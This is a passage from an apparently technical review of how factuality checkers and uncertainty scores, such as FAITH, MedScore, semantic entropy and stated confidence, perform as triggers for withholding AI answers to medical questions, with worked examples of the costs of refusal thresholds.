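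The difficulty seems to come from the kind of text. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a similar check on biographies and encyclopedic topics, where only 13 of 410 claims (3%) needed surrounding context to make sense. In the medical replies, 21 of the 75 claims produced with FActScore's instructions (28%) needed it. For medical answers, *MedSNIP* (2026) instead merges any claim that a reader couldn't verify on its own into neighbouring claims.

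MedScore's rewriting can also make bad advice look better. Its instructions are to rewrite "do something" as a statement that doing it is helpful for some conditions. "Take ibuprofen for your pain" could become "Taking ibuprofen is helpful for pain", which is true in general even if this patient can't take it safely. In an example Huang and colleagues take from Yahoo! Answers, someone asks how to lose weight quickly. The reply begins "not the healthiest but starve yourself", then adds that the writer doesn't recommend it. MedScore's first claim from this reply is that starving oneself is not considered a healthy way to lose weight. A checker would accept that claim, although the reply offered starvation as an option.

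### One set of answers, many scores

Huang and colleagues scored the 300 rewritten replies using each way of splitting them into claims and four ways of checking the claims. In two of the checks, GPT-4o or OpenBioLLM, a version of Llama 3 with further medical training, relied on its own knowledge. In the other two, Mistral Small 3 compared the claims with the doctor's original reply or with passages from medical texts.

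| Splitting method | GPT-4o's knowledge | OpenBioLLM's knowledge | Doctor's original reply | Medical texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 32.0% | 84.3% | 80.9% | 45.3% |
| MedScore | 70.5% | 95.1% | 93.4% | 63.0% |
| VeriScore | 81.9% | 94.3% | 94.4% | 65.2% |

The average score of the same replies ranges from 32% to 95%. Part of the difference comes from how the checkers treat invalid claims. GPT-4o tended to mark them false, as its instructions required for any claim it couldn't verify, while OpenBioLLM marked most of them true. VeriScore's averages also leave out replies in which it found no claims.

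A fixed threshold is therefore meaningless unless the whole scoring procedure is specified. A hospital that withheld answers scoring below 60% would release most answers under some of these combinations and probably withhold most under others. A percentile threshold avoids this problem, but changing the checker could still change which answers fall below it. Huang and colleagues recommend using several scores rather than one.

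Scores against medical texts were also lower because the retrieved passages didn't always cover the claim being checked. For each claim, the search program fetched five passages from research literature, clinical reference articles and textbooks. If none of them covered the point, the checker usually marked the claim false, which Huang and colleagues give as the main reason that true claims failed. FAITH instead drops claims whose entities are missing from its graph. A gap in coverage can therefore cause a text checker to withhold a good answer, and FAITH to release one that it has barely checked.

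One remedy is to record missing evidence separately. The checker in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) labels each claim as supported, refuted, ambiguous or without evidence. A refusal rule could then withhold answers that contain refuted claims and send answers with claims that lack evidence to a doctor.

Such gaps may be common. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), medical experts examined the top 16 passages that MedCPT, the search program Huang and colleagues used, retrieved for each of 200 medical questions. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passage. Kim and colleagues searched with whole questions, some of them long patient histories, so a search for a single short claim may do better.

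### Checking text and a graph together

*TripleCheck* (González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek, 2025), from the drug company Novo Nordisk, checks answers that a model has written from retrieved documents against both those documents and a biomedical graph. It splits each answer into three-part claims and labels each claim as supported by both sources, the graph only, the documents only, or neither, with a separate flag for contradictions. If the graph has no matching fact, a language model reads documents that mention both of the claim's entities. The system can therefore detect contradictions without the negative cosine similarity that FAITH relies on.

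The separate labels can distinguish a false claim from a missing citation. SciFact pairs scientific claims with research abstracts. One claim is that vitamin B12 deficiency raises blood levels of homocysteine, an amino acid. The claim is well established, and TripleCheck found it in the graph, but the paired abstract doesn't support it. About 10% of the claims that SciFact labels as unsupported or contradicted were of this kind.

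TripleCheck's F1 score on SciFact was 0.70. The best score in the comparison was 0.79, from a smaller model trained to judge whether one medical text follows from another. González and colleagues also asked one biomedical researcher to review 30 examples, and the researcher found the breakdown into claims helpful. They did not test refusal. Their graph is proprietary, so others can copy the design but not repeat the experiment exactly.

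*MedRAGChecker* (2026) similarly checks three-part claims against retrieved text and links them to a graph. It calls claim extraction "a standard and solved step". That may be true of statements such as "ibuprofen may cause gastrointestinal bleeding", but MedScore's results suggest that it isn't yet true of conditional advice.

### FAITH and the clinicians

Zhou and colleagues tested FAITH against the judgement of 20 clinicians in the UK, each with at least five years of practice. The clinicians graded responses from 1 to 5 for factuality, relevance and potential harm, and gave an overall grade. Each assessed five responses, drawn at random from a pool based on 16 questions in MS-AKT, a multiple-choice set. The responses came from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 or the official answers. At least two clinicians graded each response, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.64, which is usually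 considered substantial (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement).

FAITH's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.696 with the clinicians' ratings, the highest of any method Zhou and colleagues tried. BLEU-4, the word-matching measure, had a correlation of only 0.081.

Twenty clinicians each assessed five responses, and each response was assessed at least twice, so the 100 assessments cover at most 50 responses. For FAITH's correlation of 0.696 across 50 responses, the usual 95% confidence interval is about 0.52 to 0.82. The real uncertainty is probably greater because responses to the same question are not independent. The interval for BLEU-4, which measures word matching, is about −0.20 to 0.35, so FAITH's advantage over it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, a sample of this size could not reliably distinguish FAITH from a method with a correlation of, for example, 0.6.

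FAITH again had the highest correlation with expert factuality ratings of the methods compared, at 0.61, in a larger test on FactPICO, a collection of 345 summaries of clinical trials. But the summaries restate published trials, so this is weaker evidence of how well FAITH scores answers to patients' questions.

Both tests also mix responses from different sources, which can raise a correlation without helping a refusal system. The clinicians rated the official answers highest, then GPT-4o's, then Llama 3.1's. Suppose the average ratings were 4.6, 4.0 and 3.2, with a standard deviation of 0.6 within each group (invented numbers). A score that gave every response its source's average rating would have a correlation of 0.69 with the clinicians' ratings. But as a trigger for refusing GPT-4o's answers it would have an AUROC of 0.5, because all of those answers would get the same score.

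FAITH is computed without information about a response's source, so it is unlikely to perform this badly. But the example shows that a correlation of 0.696 is compatible with a wide range of performance on one model's answers. Separate correlations for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 would have been more informative, although each would have been based on fewer than 20 responses if the three sources were equally represented.

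### Finding the worst claim

The clinicians also marked the most incorrect claim in each explanation they rated below 5 for factuality. Zhou and colleagues compared these marks with the claims that FAITH scored lowest. Of the claims FAITH picked out, 65% matched a clinician's choice (precision 0.65), and it found 59% of the clinicians' choices (recall 0.59). In 83.6% of the explanations, the clinician's choice was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims.

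The last figure is weaker evidence if the explanations are short, because five claims picked at random would often include the marked one. The chance is 25% with 20 claims, 50% with ten, and 83% with six, which is almost the same as FAITH's result. The precision and recall are better evidence, since random picks would rarely match the clinician's choice in a long explanation. Some mismatches may also reflect the clinicians' own priorities, since doctors may disagree about which of two errors is worse.

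This evidence is useful for a doctor who has already decided to review an answer and wants to know where to look. It is less relevant to refusal, because the test included only explanations in which a clinician had found some fault. Even a perfect explanation has a lowest-scoring claim, so a refusal trigger must detect whether that claim is wrong. Testing this would require including the explanations that received full marks.

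### Ranking models and judging one answer

A score can compare models well and still be a poor guide to single answers. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives formulas for two kinds of agreement between an automatic score and human ratings. Let X and Y be tables of the automatic scores and the human ratings, with a row for each of n questions and a column for each model, and let C be a correlation. Then

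system-level agreement = C(X̄, Ȳ),

sample-level agreement = [C(X₁, Y₁) + … + C(Xₙ, Yₙ)] / n,

where X̄ and Ȳ contain each model's average over all questions, and Xᵢ and Yᵢ contain the models' results on question i. System-level agreement is usually higher because random errors in the scores of single answers cancel out in the averages.

Suppose one model's answers have an average score of 0.42 and another's 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for each. Over 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is less than 0.007, so the average scores will almost certainly rank the models correctly. But a random answer from the better model will score higher than a random answer from the weaker one only about 54% of the time.

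Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, found the same effect among human raters. Three medical students judged whether 28 AI systems had answered 100 patients' questions about their hospital stays. All three agreed on only 40% of the responses. Yet ranking the systems by one label per response gave almost the same order as ranking them by all three, with a Kendall's τ of 0.96 (1 means the same order). The two rankings share some labels, which raises the figure, but one label per response was still enough to rank the systems.

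Automatic scores can agree with people much more closely about which systems are better than about the quality of individual reports. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), which studied AI-written research reports outside medicine, found high agreement about systems but a correlation of only 0.25 for individual reports. The correlation rose to 0.36 when the analysis included only cases on which the experts agreed.

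A checker's errors on individual facts can also cancel out in an average. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately than a checker based on the smaller model LLaMA. But most of ChatGPT's mistakes were accepting facts that Wikipedia did not support, so it estimated InstructGPT's average score at 47.6% when the human figure was 42.5%. The LLaMA checker made more mistakes, but they were balanced between wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting facts, and its estimate was 41.1%. A researcher comparing models would therefore prefer the LLaMA checker, while a hospital deciding whether to release one answer would do better with ChatGPT's judgement, perhaps with a stricter threshold.

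Much of the evidence for FAITH concerns averages. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, it separated all five language models and ranked them in the same order when other graphs replaced UMLS, but that order can stay the same even if the scores of many individual answers change. Zhou and colleagues also tested FAITH after randomly damaging 20% of UMLS. Random damage affects all topics about equally, whereas the real gaps in a medical graph are probably concentrated in subjects such as new drugs and rare diseases. A refusal system could therefore look reliable on average but fail repeatedly for patients whose care involves those subjects.

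Even sample-level agreement doesn't quite show that a score is suitable for refusal, because it is measured by comparing different models' answers to the same question, while a refusal system must compare one model's answers to different questions. Some questions produce low scores because the graph or the texts cover their subject poorly. Comparing models on one question hides this problem because the same gap affects all their scores.

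Answers with only one or two errors seem to be common, and an average score can hide those errors. The GPT-4o answers that Kim and colleagues studied were wholly correct only 68% of the time, and less often when the model had retrieved passages. Yet with those passages, 95% to 97% of the statements for which GPT-4o cited a source were true. The answers averaged about 20 statements. If each statement has an independent 98% chance of being true, all 20 will be true only 67% of the time. An answer with 19 true statements and one false one scores 95%, but so does an answer with 20 true statements if the checker wrongly rejects one.

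Even experts find single statements hard to judge. In Kim and colleagues' study, experts agreed only moderately on whether a statement was factual (Krippendorff's α of 0.51, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). No automatic score can consistently agree with clinicians who disagree with each other, and a refusal that one doctor considers a mistake may seem justified to another.

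Automatic checkers can disagree even when their accuracy is similar. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared two checkers that were right about 77% and 76% of the time, averaged over supported and unsupported claims. On 5 of 14 datasets, both checkers flagged fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. Two hospitals with similarly accurate checkers could therefore withhold quite different answers. These were general-purpose checkers from 2024, and newer ones may agree more.

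Godbole and Jia advise users to compare a checker with human judgements in their own field before relying on it. For refusal, this would mean having clinicians mark several hundred of the model's answers, including good ones, and measuring how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. They also found that adjusting the threshold on labelled examples gave more accurate estimates of a system's error rate. Adjusting the threshold changes how many claims the checker flags but not how it ranks them, so it can't fix a score that ranks a model's wrong answers above its right ones.

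## Measuring how unsure a model is about a medical answer

A fact-checker can only check claims about subjects that its graph or texts cover. An uncertainty score comes from the answering model's own output, so a system can compute one even for a drug that is not yet in any database. The score can help detect an error only if the model behaves differently when it is wrong, for example by giving its answer a lower probability or by changing the answer when asked again.

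Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, that these scores need different kinds of access to the model. Some need only the text of its replies. Others need the probabilities the model gives to words, which not every company provides. A few use the activations inside the model, so a hospital would have to run the model on its own computers to calculate them.

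### Word probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. When it answers an exam question with a single letter, the simplest uncertainty score is the probability of that letter.

Suppose the model in the ALS example gives 0.5 to the letter for SMN1, 0.4 to the letter for SOD1 and 0.1 to the letter for a virus. Its answer is SMN1, with an answer-token probability of 0.5. Shannon entropy, a measure of how widely probabilities are spread, takes the other options into account too:

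H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of option i. Here H is 0.94 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if one letter had all the probability and 1.61 if the five letters had equal shares.

In free text, many tokens contribute to the answer. The probability of an answer y to a question x is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over the L tokens:

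log P(y | x) = Σ log P(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁), for j = 1 to L.

Multiplying token probabilities makes a long answer look more doubtful than a short one, even if the model was equally sure of every token. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of 0.35, and thirty have a product of 0.04. Length normalisation corrects for this by dividing the sum of the log probabilities by the number of tokens. Perplexity, another common score, is the exponential of the negative of this average.

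Averaging over tokens, like FAITH's averaging over claims, can hide a low score on the part that matters. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, and the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the gene's name, the one word that matters, and 0.99 to each of the other 19. The length-normalised probability is still 0.95.

Predictive entropy applies the same calculation to several answers. The system samples B answers to the question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and averages their negative log-probabilities:

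PE = −(1/B) Σ log P(y⁽ᵇ⁾ | x), for b = 1 to B.

Length-normalised entropy divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length before averaging.

Neither version separates uncertainty about the facts from variation in wording, a problem that *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) attributes to token probabilities in general. For example, a model that is certain the gene is SOD1 but equally likely to use any of four phrasings has a predictive entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. A model that is equally likely to answer SOD1 or SMN1, with only one phrasing for each, has a lower entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, even though it is less certain about the gene.

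### Comparing repeated answers

A system without access to probabilities can ask the model the same question several times and compare the replies. The simplest score is agreement, the share of replies that match the most common one. For multiple-choice questions, this only requires counting. For free-text answers, the system also has to decide which replies match. Lexical similarity does this by comparing their words, which works badly for medical answers. For example, "The cause is a mutation in SOD1" and "The cause is a mutation in SMN1" name different genes but differ in only one word.

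Semantic entropy compares meanings instead. A smaller language model judges whether each of two answers implies the other, and the system groups them together only if the implication holds both ways. "Lou Gehrig's disease" and "amyotrophic lateral sclerosis" should end up in the same group because they are names for one disease. "Motor neuron disease" should not join them, since ALS implies motor neuron disease but the reverse is false. If N answers fall into groups of size n₁, n₂ and so on, then

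SE = −Σ (n꜀/N) ln(n꜀/N), summed over the groups c.

For ten answers split 7, 2 and 1 by meaning, this is

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80 nats.

If all ten answers had different meanings, the result would be ln 10, or 2.30. Some papers, such as *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), use base-2 logarithms and report the result in bits, which makes the 7-2-1 split 1.16. A threshold chosen in one unit has to be converted before it is used with the other.

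Semantic entropy uses slightly more information than agreement. Ten answers split 7, 1, 1 and 1 have the same 70% agreement as ten split 7, 2 and 1, but their entropy is higher, at 0.94, because the minority answers are more scattered.

Ten identical answers form one group, so the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, the lowest possible value. The formula doesn't measure whether the answer is true. A model that wrongly answers SMN1 all ten times gets the same entropy as one that correctly answers SOD1 all ten times, so any threshold on semantic entropy withholds both answers or neither. Confident errors like this are the main weakness of uncertainty triggers.

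A score of zero can also occur by chance. If a model answers SMN1 in 80% of its replies, five samples will all give that answer about 33% of the time, and ten samples about 11% of the time. More samples reduce this risk, but each one requires another call to the model.

The entropy also applies to the question as a whole, so with a 7-2-1 split it is 0.80 whether the user sees the majority answer or the answer that appeared once. A system that uses it should therefore release a reply from the largest group.

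If the model answers immediately with a letter, repeated sampling only roughly estimates probabilities that a single call could give exactly. Repeated sampling is more useful when the model reasons before it answers. Once the model has settled on SMN1 in its reasoning, the letter it gives is likely to have a probability near 1, even if it would have settled on SOD1 in another attempt, so only sampling again would reveal the disagreement.

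### Asking the model about its own answer

Developers can also ask the model how confident it is, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. The model may give the number along with its answer, or in reply to a second prompt that contains the question and the answer. This stated confidence works with any chatbot and is easy for a doctor to read. However, the model generates the number as text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the model's word probabilities or to how often the model is right.

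Self-verification asks for more than a number. Wu, Yu and Zhou (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering*, proposed a version called Two-phase Verification. The model first gives its answer with a step-by-step explanation, then writes a question to test each step. It answers every one of these questions twice, once with no context and once with the statement under test in front of it. A smaller model compares the two answers by checking implication in both directions, as in semantic entropy. The score is

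Uncertainty level = inconsistent statements / all statements in the explanation.

In the ALS example, one statement is that mutations in SMN1 cause the disease, and the test question might be "Mutations in which gene cause ALS?" When the model is shown the statement, it will probably repeat SMN1. Without the statement, it may name SOD1, and the mismatch raises the answer's uncertainty level. If the explanation has five statements and the other four are consistent, that level is 0.2. Like FAITH's average, this measure gives the statement that decides the answer no more weight than a background statement.

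This procedure has features of both a factuality trigger and an uncertainty trigger. Like FAITH, it breaks an answer into claims and tests each one, so it can show a doctor which statement failed. But it tests them against the model's own answers. If the model has firmly learned the wrong gene, it will name SMN1 both times and the false statement will pass. Wu and colleagues tried to add outside knowledge by retrieving Wikipedia passages for the test questions, but the passages were often barely relevant. With a better medical source, the procedure would become a factuality trigger.

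The scores also require different amounts of computation. The table below gives typical figures for one medical question. Its last row assumes an explanation with five statements, one model call to write the test questions and a separate call for each answer.

| Score | Calls to the model | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token or sequence probability | 1 | Token probabilities |
| Predictive or length-normalised entropy | 5 to 10 | Token probabilities |
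| Agreement among answers | 10 to 40 | Text only |
| Semantic entropy | 5 to 10, plus comparisons by a smaller model | Text only, if the system counts answers |
| Stated confidence | 1 or 2 | Text only |
| Two-phase Verification | About 12, plus comparisons by a smaller model | Text only |

Another version of semantic entropy weights each group by the probabilities of its answers instead of the number of answers, so it also needs token probabilities.

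### The first medical tests

In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues at Google (2023) tested agreement among a model's sampled answers as a refusal trigger. They used Flan-PaLM, the general model from which they built Med-PaLM, a medical model introduced in the same paper. They sampled 41 reasoned answers to each MedQA question, took the most common choice as the answer, and withheld it if too few of the samples agreed. Flan-PaLM's accuracy was 67.6% on all the questions and rose to 82.5% on those it still answered when 45% were deferred.

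At these rates, the system would answer 55 of every 100 questions and get about 45 right. Without refusals, the model would get about 68 of the 100 right, so the 45 withheld answers would include about 22 right ones and 23 wrong ones. The trigger removed most of the errors, but nearly half of its refusals withheld correct answers. With a perfect ranking, all 55 answers would have been correct. Singhal and colleagues described the test as preliminary and the score as a simple proxy for uncertainty.

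The results were much worse in Wu and colleagues' 2024 study, which tested two small versions of Llama 2, a free model from Meta, on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. The average AUROC was 0.49 for lexical similarity, 0.53 for both semantic entropy and predictive entropy, and 0.55 for length-normalised entropy. A refusal system using any of these scores would have done little better than withholding answers at random. Two-phase Verification had the highest average, 0.59.

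That lead was uneven, with Two-phase Verification coming first in three of the six combinations of model and question set. Its best result was 0.65, for the larger model on MedQA. An earlier form of self-verification, which compares the independent answer directly with the original statement, averaged 0.57. On PubMedQA with the smaller model, it scored 0.69, compared with 0.61 for Two-phase Verification. Asking the model whether each statement was true averaged 0.53, so writing separate test questions seems to have helped.

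The models' weakness probably explains much of this. The smaller Llama 2 got only 30% of the MedQA questions right, and guessing at random among the five options would get 20%. If the model either knew an answer or guessed at random, more than half of its correct answers were lucky. No uncertainty score can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one, because the model is equally unsure of both. Wu and colleagues also sampled only five answers per question for the entropy scores. Their results are good evidence about Llama 2 but weak evidence about how well the same scores work on models that know most of the material.

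### Stated confidence against token probability

Doctors and patients are more likely to see a model's stated confidence than any other score, so it matters whether that number indicates how likely the answer is to be correct. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) tested this on nine models, including GPT-4o and several free ones. They asked each model 2,522 of MedQA's US questions, requesting only a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and recorded the probability the model assigned to that letter.

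All nine models typically stated more than 80% confidence whether they were right or wrong, usually in multiples of five. GPT-3.5 was an extreme case. The best cut-off for its stated confidence was 98%, but 95% of its right answers and 91% of its wrong ones were above that, so a refusal rule based on stated confidence would hardly have changed its accuracy.

The letter's probability separated right from wrong better in every model:

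| Model | Stated confidence (AUROC) | Token probability (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |

Token probabilities were also too high on average, but a refusal system can still work if correct answers tend to get higher probabilities than wrong ones. For GPT-4o, the best cut-off was so high that it rounds to 100%. Answers above it were right 98% of the time, and answers below it 66% of the time. Since GPT-4o got 89% of all the questions right, a system with this cut-off would answer about 72% of them, and two thirds of the answers it withheld would be correct. Bentegeac and colleagues appear to have chosen the cut-off on the same questions they used to measure its performance, so these figures may be slightly optimistic.

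The entropy of the letters did no better than the probability of the chosen letter. For GPT-4o, both had an AUROC of 0.87, so considering the other options added little. Perplexity, which covers every token in the reply, did worse. For Llama 3.1-70b, its AUROC was 0.77, against 0.84. The prompt dictated most of the reply, and averaging over those predictable words probably diluted the information in the letter.

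Token probability predicted whether an answer was correct best in the most accurate models and worst when the questions were too hard for the model. On exam questions from mainland China, its AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for the smallest Llama. Medical subject mattered less, and Bentegeac and colleagues found no significant difference between questions on basic science and those on clinical knowledge.

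The researchers acknowledge two important limits of the study. Each answer was a single letter, whereas a reply to a patient has no single token that carries the answer. The models also answered without reasoning first, though most current models do reason. The researchers had to leave out Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini because these did not provide token probabilities at the time.

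### Eleven specialties and six types of question

In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested scores on models that explain their answers. They gave ten open models 1,810 multiple-choice questions, 870 from six common specialties, such as cardiology and paediatrics, and 940 from five fields that medical tests often neglect, such as occupational therapy. They sorted the questions into six types: diagnosis, treatment, diagnostic tests, definitions, procedures and "other". Each model wrote a free-form answer that included the letter of its choice.

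Semantic entropy, computed from ten answers grouped by the chosen option, gave the best results overall, ahead of average token probability, the probability of the whole answer, and confidence stated in a second step. Repeating the experiment with more random sampling barely changed the ranking of the models. In that repeat, the AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.67 for Mistral-7B to 0.90 for DeepSeek-R1-70B, a model trained to reason.

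This is consistent with Bentegeac and colleagues' good results for token probability. They measured only the token that contained the decision, while Testoni and Calixto measured all the tokens of a long answer, most of which had little to do with whether the choice was right. If a model answers directly with a letter, the letter's probability is therefore a good score and takes almost no extra computation, but if the model writes an explanation, the evidence is stronger for semantic entropy.

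Testoni and Calixto also shuffled the options each time they sampled an answer. Some models favour a position, such as the first option, when they are uncertain of the answer. With a fixed order, such a model would choose the same option ten times and appear certain. With shuffling, its answers vary and the entropy rises. Shuffling, stronger models and more samples may all help explain why semantic entropy did so much better here than in Wu and colleagues' study. Shuffling is an easy precaution when testing a model on exam questions, but it has no equivalent for a patient's question, which comes without options.

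The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the best AUROC in many of the comparisons, although it was often wrong. In the repeat with more random sampling, it got 42% of the questions right and had an AUROC of 0.87, while the reasoning model s1.1-32B got 84% right with an AUROC of 0.85. A weak model makes many mistakes on questions where it lacks the relevant knowledge, and its answers to those vary widely. A strong model gets most of those questions right, so a larger share of its remaining errors may be ones it repeats consistently. Even with a perfect refusal trigger, Llama-3.2-3B could correctly answer only 42% of the questions, against 84% for s1.1-32B, so its higher AUROC doesn't make it the better choice.

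Training a model on medical text didn't reliably improve its uncertainty scores. On questions about procedures, OpenBioLLM-70B had the highest accuracy, at 72%, but the worst calibration and the worst separation of right answers from wrong ones. Procedure questions were difficult for all the models, and definitions were generally the easiest. Semantic entropy generally separated right from wrong answers less well on harder question types, where a refusal system has the most errors to catch.

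The results for GPT-4.1, a commercial model from OpenAI, also varied by specialty. Testoni and Calixto found an AUROC of 0.95 in clinical psychology, 0.90 in cardiology, 0.75 in gastroenterology and 0.71 in clinical laboratory science. These differences are uncertain because some of the figures depend on few wrong answers. GPT-4.1 got about 89% of the 145 cardiology questions right, so its AUROC there depends on about 15 wrong answers, and its AUROC in clinical psychology depends on six or seven. The results are a good reason to test a score separately in each specialty, but they aren't enough to conclude that the score separates GPT-4.1's right and wrong answers better in cardiology than in gastroenterology.

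In speech and language pathology, unlike all the other fields, every model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Even GPT-4.1 got only 31% right, with an AUROC of 0.50. Large and small models did about equally badly, which is surprising because most of them did well in the other neglected fields. The questions or their answer key may be faulty, in which case neither the accuracy nor the AUROC means much.

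Ten samples per question may be too slow or expensive for a busy clinic, so Testoni and Calixto looked for a substitute in the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B. They counted the tokens in the reasoning, the questions the model posed to itself and the uses of the word "Wait", then fitted a linear formula to predict whether the answer was right. The formula performed nearly as well as semantic entropy and needed only one call. But fitting it requires labelled examples, and they used 40% of the questions for this.

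The method may also need refitting for each model. Longer reasoning was a sign of error in both DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B, but the word "Wait" lowered the predicted chance of a correct answer for DeepSeek-R1-70B and raised it for s1.1-32B. In the less common specialties, the method worked well only for DeepSeek-R1-70B. It can't be used when a company hides the model's reasoning.

### Newer models

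*Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (Martinez, 2026) tested self-verification again, combining Two-phase Verification with several copies of a model acting as different specialists. On 250 MedQA questions chosen because they produced a lot of disagreement, calibration error was 0.091, 74% lower than with a single specialist. AUROC rose by only 0.056, to 0.63. In separate tests of the parts, most of the improvement in calibration came from verification, and the improvement in AUROC came from using several specialists. Refusal depends on ranking, which AUROC measures, so this is a small gain for a dozen or more model calls, although the questions were unusually hard.

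Models' stated confidence has come to match their accuracy more closely. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six commercial models 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. The mean calibration error was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.063 for GPT-5, compared with 0.127 for the older GPT-4o. Across the models, the error varied by specialty, from 0.041 for skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident.

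These figures leave open whether stated confidence would work as a trigger, because calibration error doesn't measure how well a score ranks answers.

Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) did measure the ranking in *Jev in Medicine*. They asked GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, to state a probability for every option on three medical question sets. At the model's default reasoning level, the AUROC was 0.80 on MetaMedQA (an altered version of MedQA), 0.77 on difficult diagnostic cases, and 0.73 on PubMedQA. The best AUROC for stated confidence in Bentegeac and colleagues' study was 0.70, from GPT-4o. The two studies used different questions and prompts, so the model doesn't explain all of the difference, but stated confidence is no longer close to useless.

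GPT-6 Sol's confidence in its answers was still far too high. It gave a probability of 0.9 or more to 93% of its MetaMedQA answers, including 180 of its 237 wrong ones. Some of the errors were unusual because MetaMedQA includes questions about a fictional organ and questions with no valid answer. In about 148 of the 237 errors, the correct choice was "I don't know or cannot answer", which GPT-6 Sol rarely chose.

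A model's stated probabilities can be high on average and still rank its answers usefully. When the researchers accepted only the 53% of GPT-6 Sol's MetaMedQA answers with the highest stated probabilities, 94.2% were right, compared with 82.7% of all its answers. Jev, which returns probabilities for a fixed list of options and writes no text, was much better calibrated on these questions, with a calibration error of 0.063 against GPT-6 Sol's 0.146. Yet the 50% of Jev's answers with the highest probabilities were right 93.9% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-6 Sol's top 53%.

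Correcting a model's confidence does not guarantee that withholding its doubtful answers will help much. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two open models that were strongly overconfident on medical exam questions. Rescaling their probabilities with a single number removed most of the calibration error, but withholding doubtful answers helped substantially only for the more accurate model.

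Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho requested token probabilities from GPT-6 Sol with reasoning turned off, but the data were incomplete. A hospital using a commercial model like this may therefore have to choose between stated probabilities, which take one call, and repeated answers, which take about ten. Medical evidence still favours repeated answers, but most of it comes from open models that are now old. Repetition also has limits on hard questions. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used scores based on agreement and entropy, and found that o1, Gemini and DeepSeek models were overconfident on medical reasoning problems that they often got wrong.

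A score that works on one kind of question may also fail on another. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores on four non-medical tasks with three small, older models. When the scores were ranked by AUROC on each task, the average Kendall's τ between tasks for a given model was only 0.09 to 0.13, so a score's rank on one task was a poor predictor of its rank on another. In one case, reply length predicted errors better than any of the uncertainty scores, with an AUROC of 0.75. Before using a score on patients' questions, a hospital should therefore test it on answers to such questions, with reply length as a baseline, even if the score did well on MedQA.

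## Setting the threshold and paying for it in unanswered questions

A score ranks a model's answers from most to least trustworthy, but someone still has to decide where in that ranking the system should stop answering. One option is to withhold a fixed share of answers, as Zhou and colleagues did when they tested FAITH with shares from 5% to 50%. The other options are to base the threshold on the harm a mistake would do or to set a limit on the error rate.

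### The arithmetic of a percentile threshold

To set a percentile threshold, a developer scores the answers to a set of questions, sorts them, and places the cut-off so that a chosen fraction f falls on the wrong side. Suppose there are N answers, of which a share A is right, and that a share a of the withheld answers is right. The system releases (1 − f)N answers. It started with AN right answers and withheld f·a·N of them, so among the released answers

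selective accuracy = (A − f·a) / (1 − f).

For 1,000 questions with A = 80%, f = 20% and a = 50%, the system withholds 200 answers, which avoids 100 errors but also loses 100 correct answers. Of the 800 answers it releases, 700 (87.5%) are right. The table compares this result with random and perfect withholding, and does the same for a model that gets 95% of the questions right.

| Overall accuracy | How the system picks 200 answers to withhold | Accuracy of withheld answers | Selective accuracy | Errors avoided | Correct answers lost |
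|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | At random | 80% | 80% | 40 | 160 |
| 80% | By an imperfect score | 50% | 87.5% | 100 | 100 |
| 80% | Perfectly | 0% | 100% | 200 | 0 |
| 95% | At random | 95% | 95% | 10 | 190 |
| 95% | By an imperfect score | 85% | 97.5% | 30 | 170 |
| 95% | Perfectly | 75% | 100% | 50 | 150 |

With the better model, the system loses 170 correct answers to avoid 30 errors, or nearly six for each error. The ratio is this high because the system refuses 200 questions but the model makes only 50 errors. The score caught a larger share of errors for this model (30 of 50, or 60%) than for the weaker one (half).

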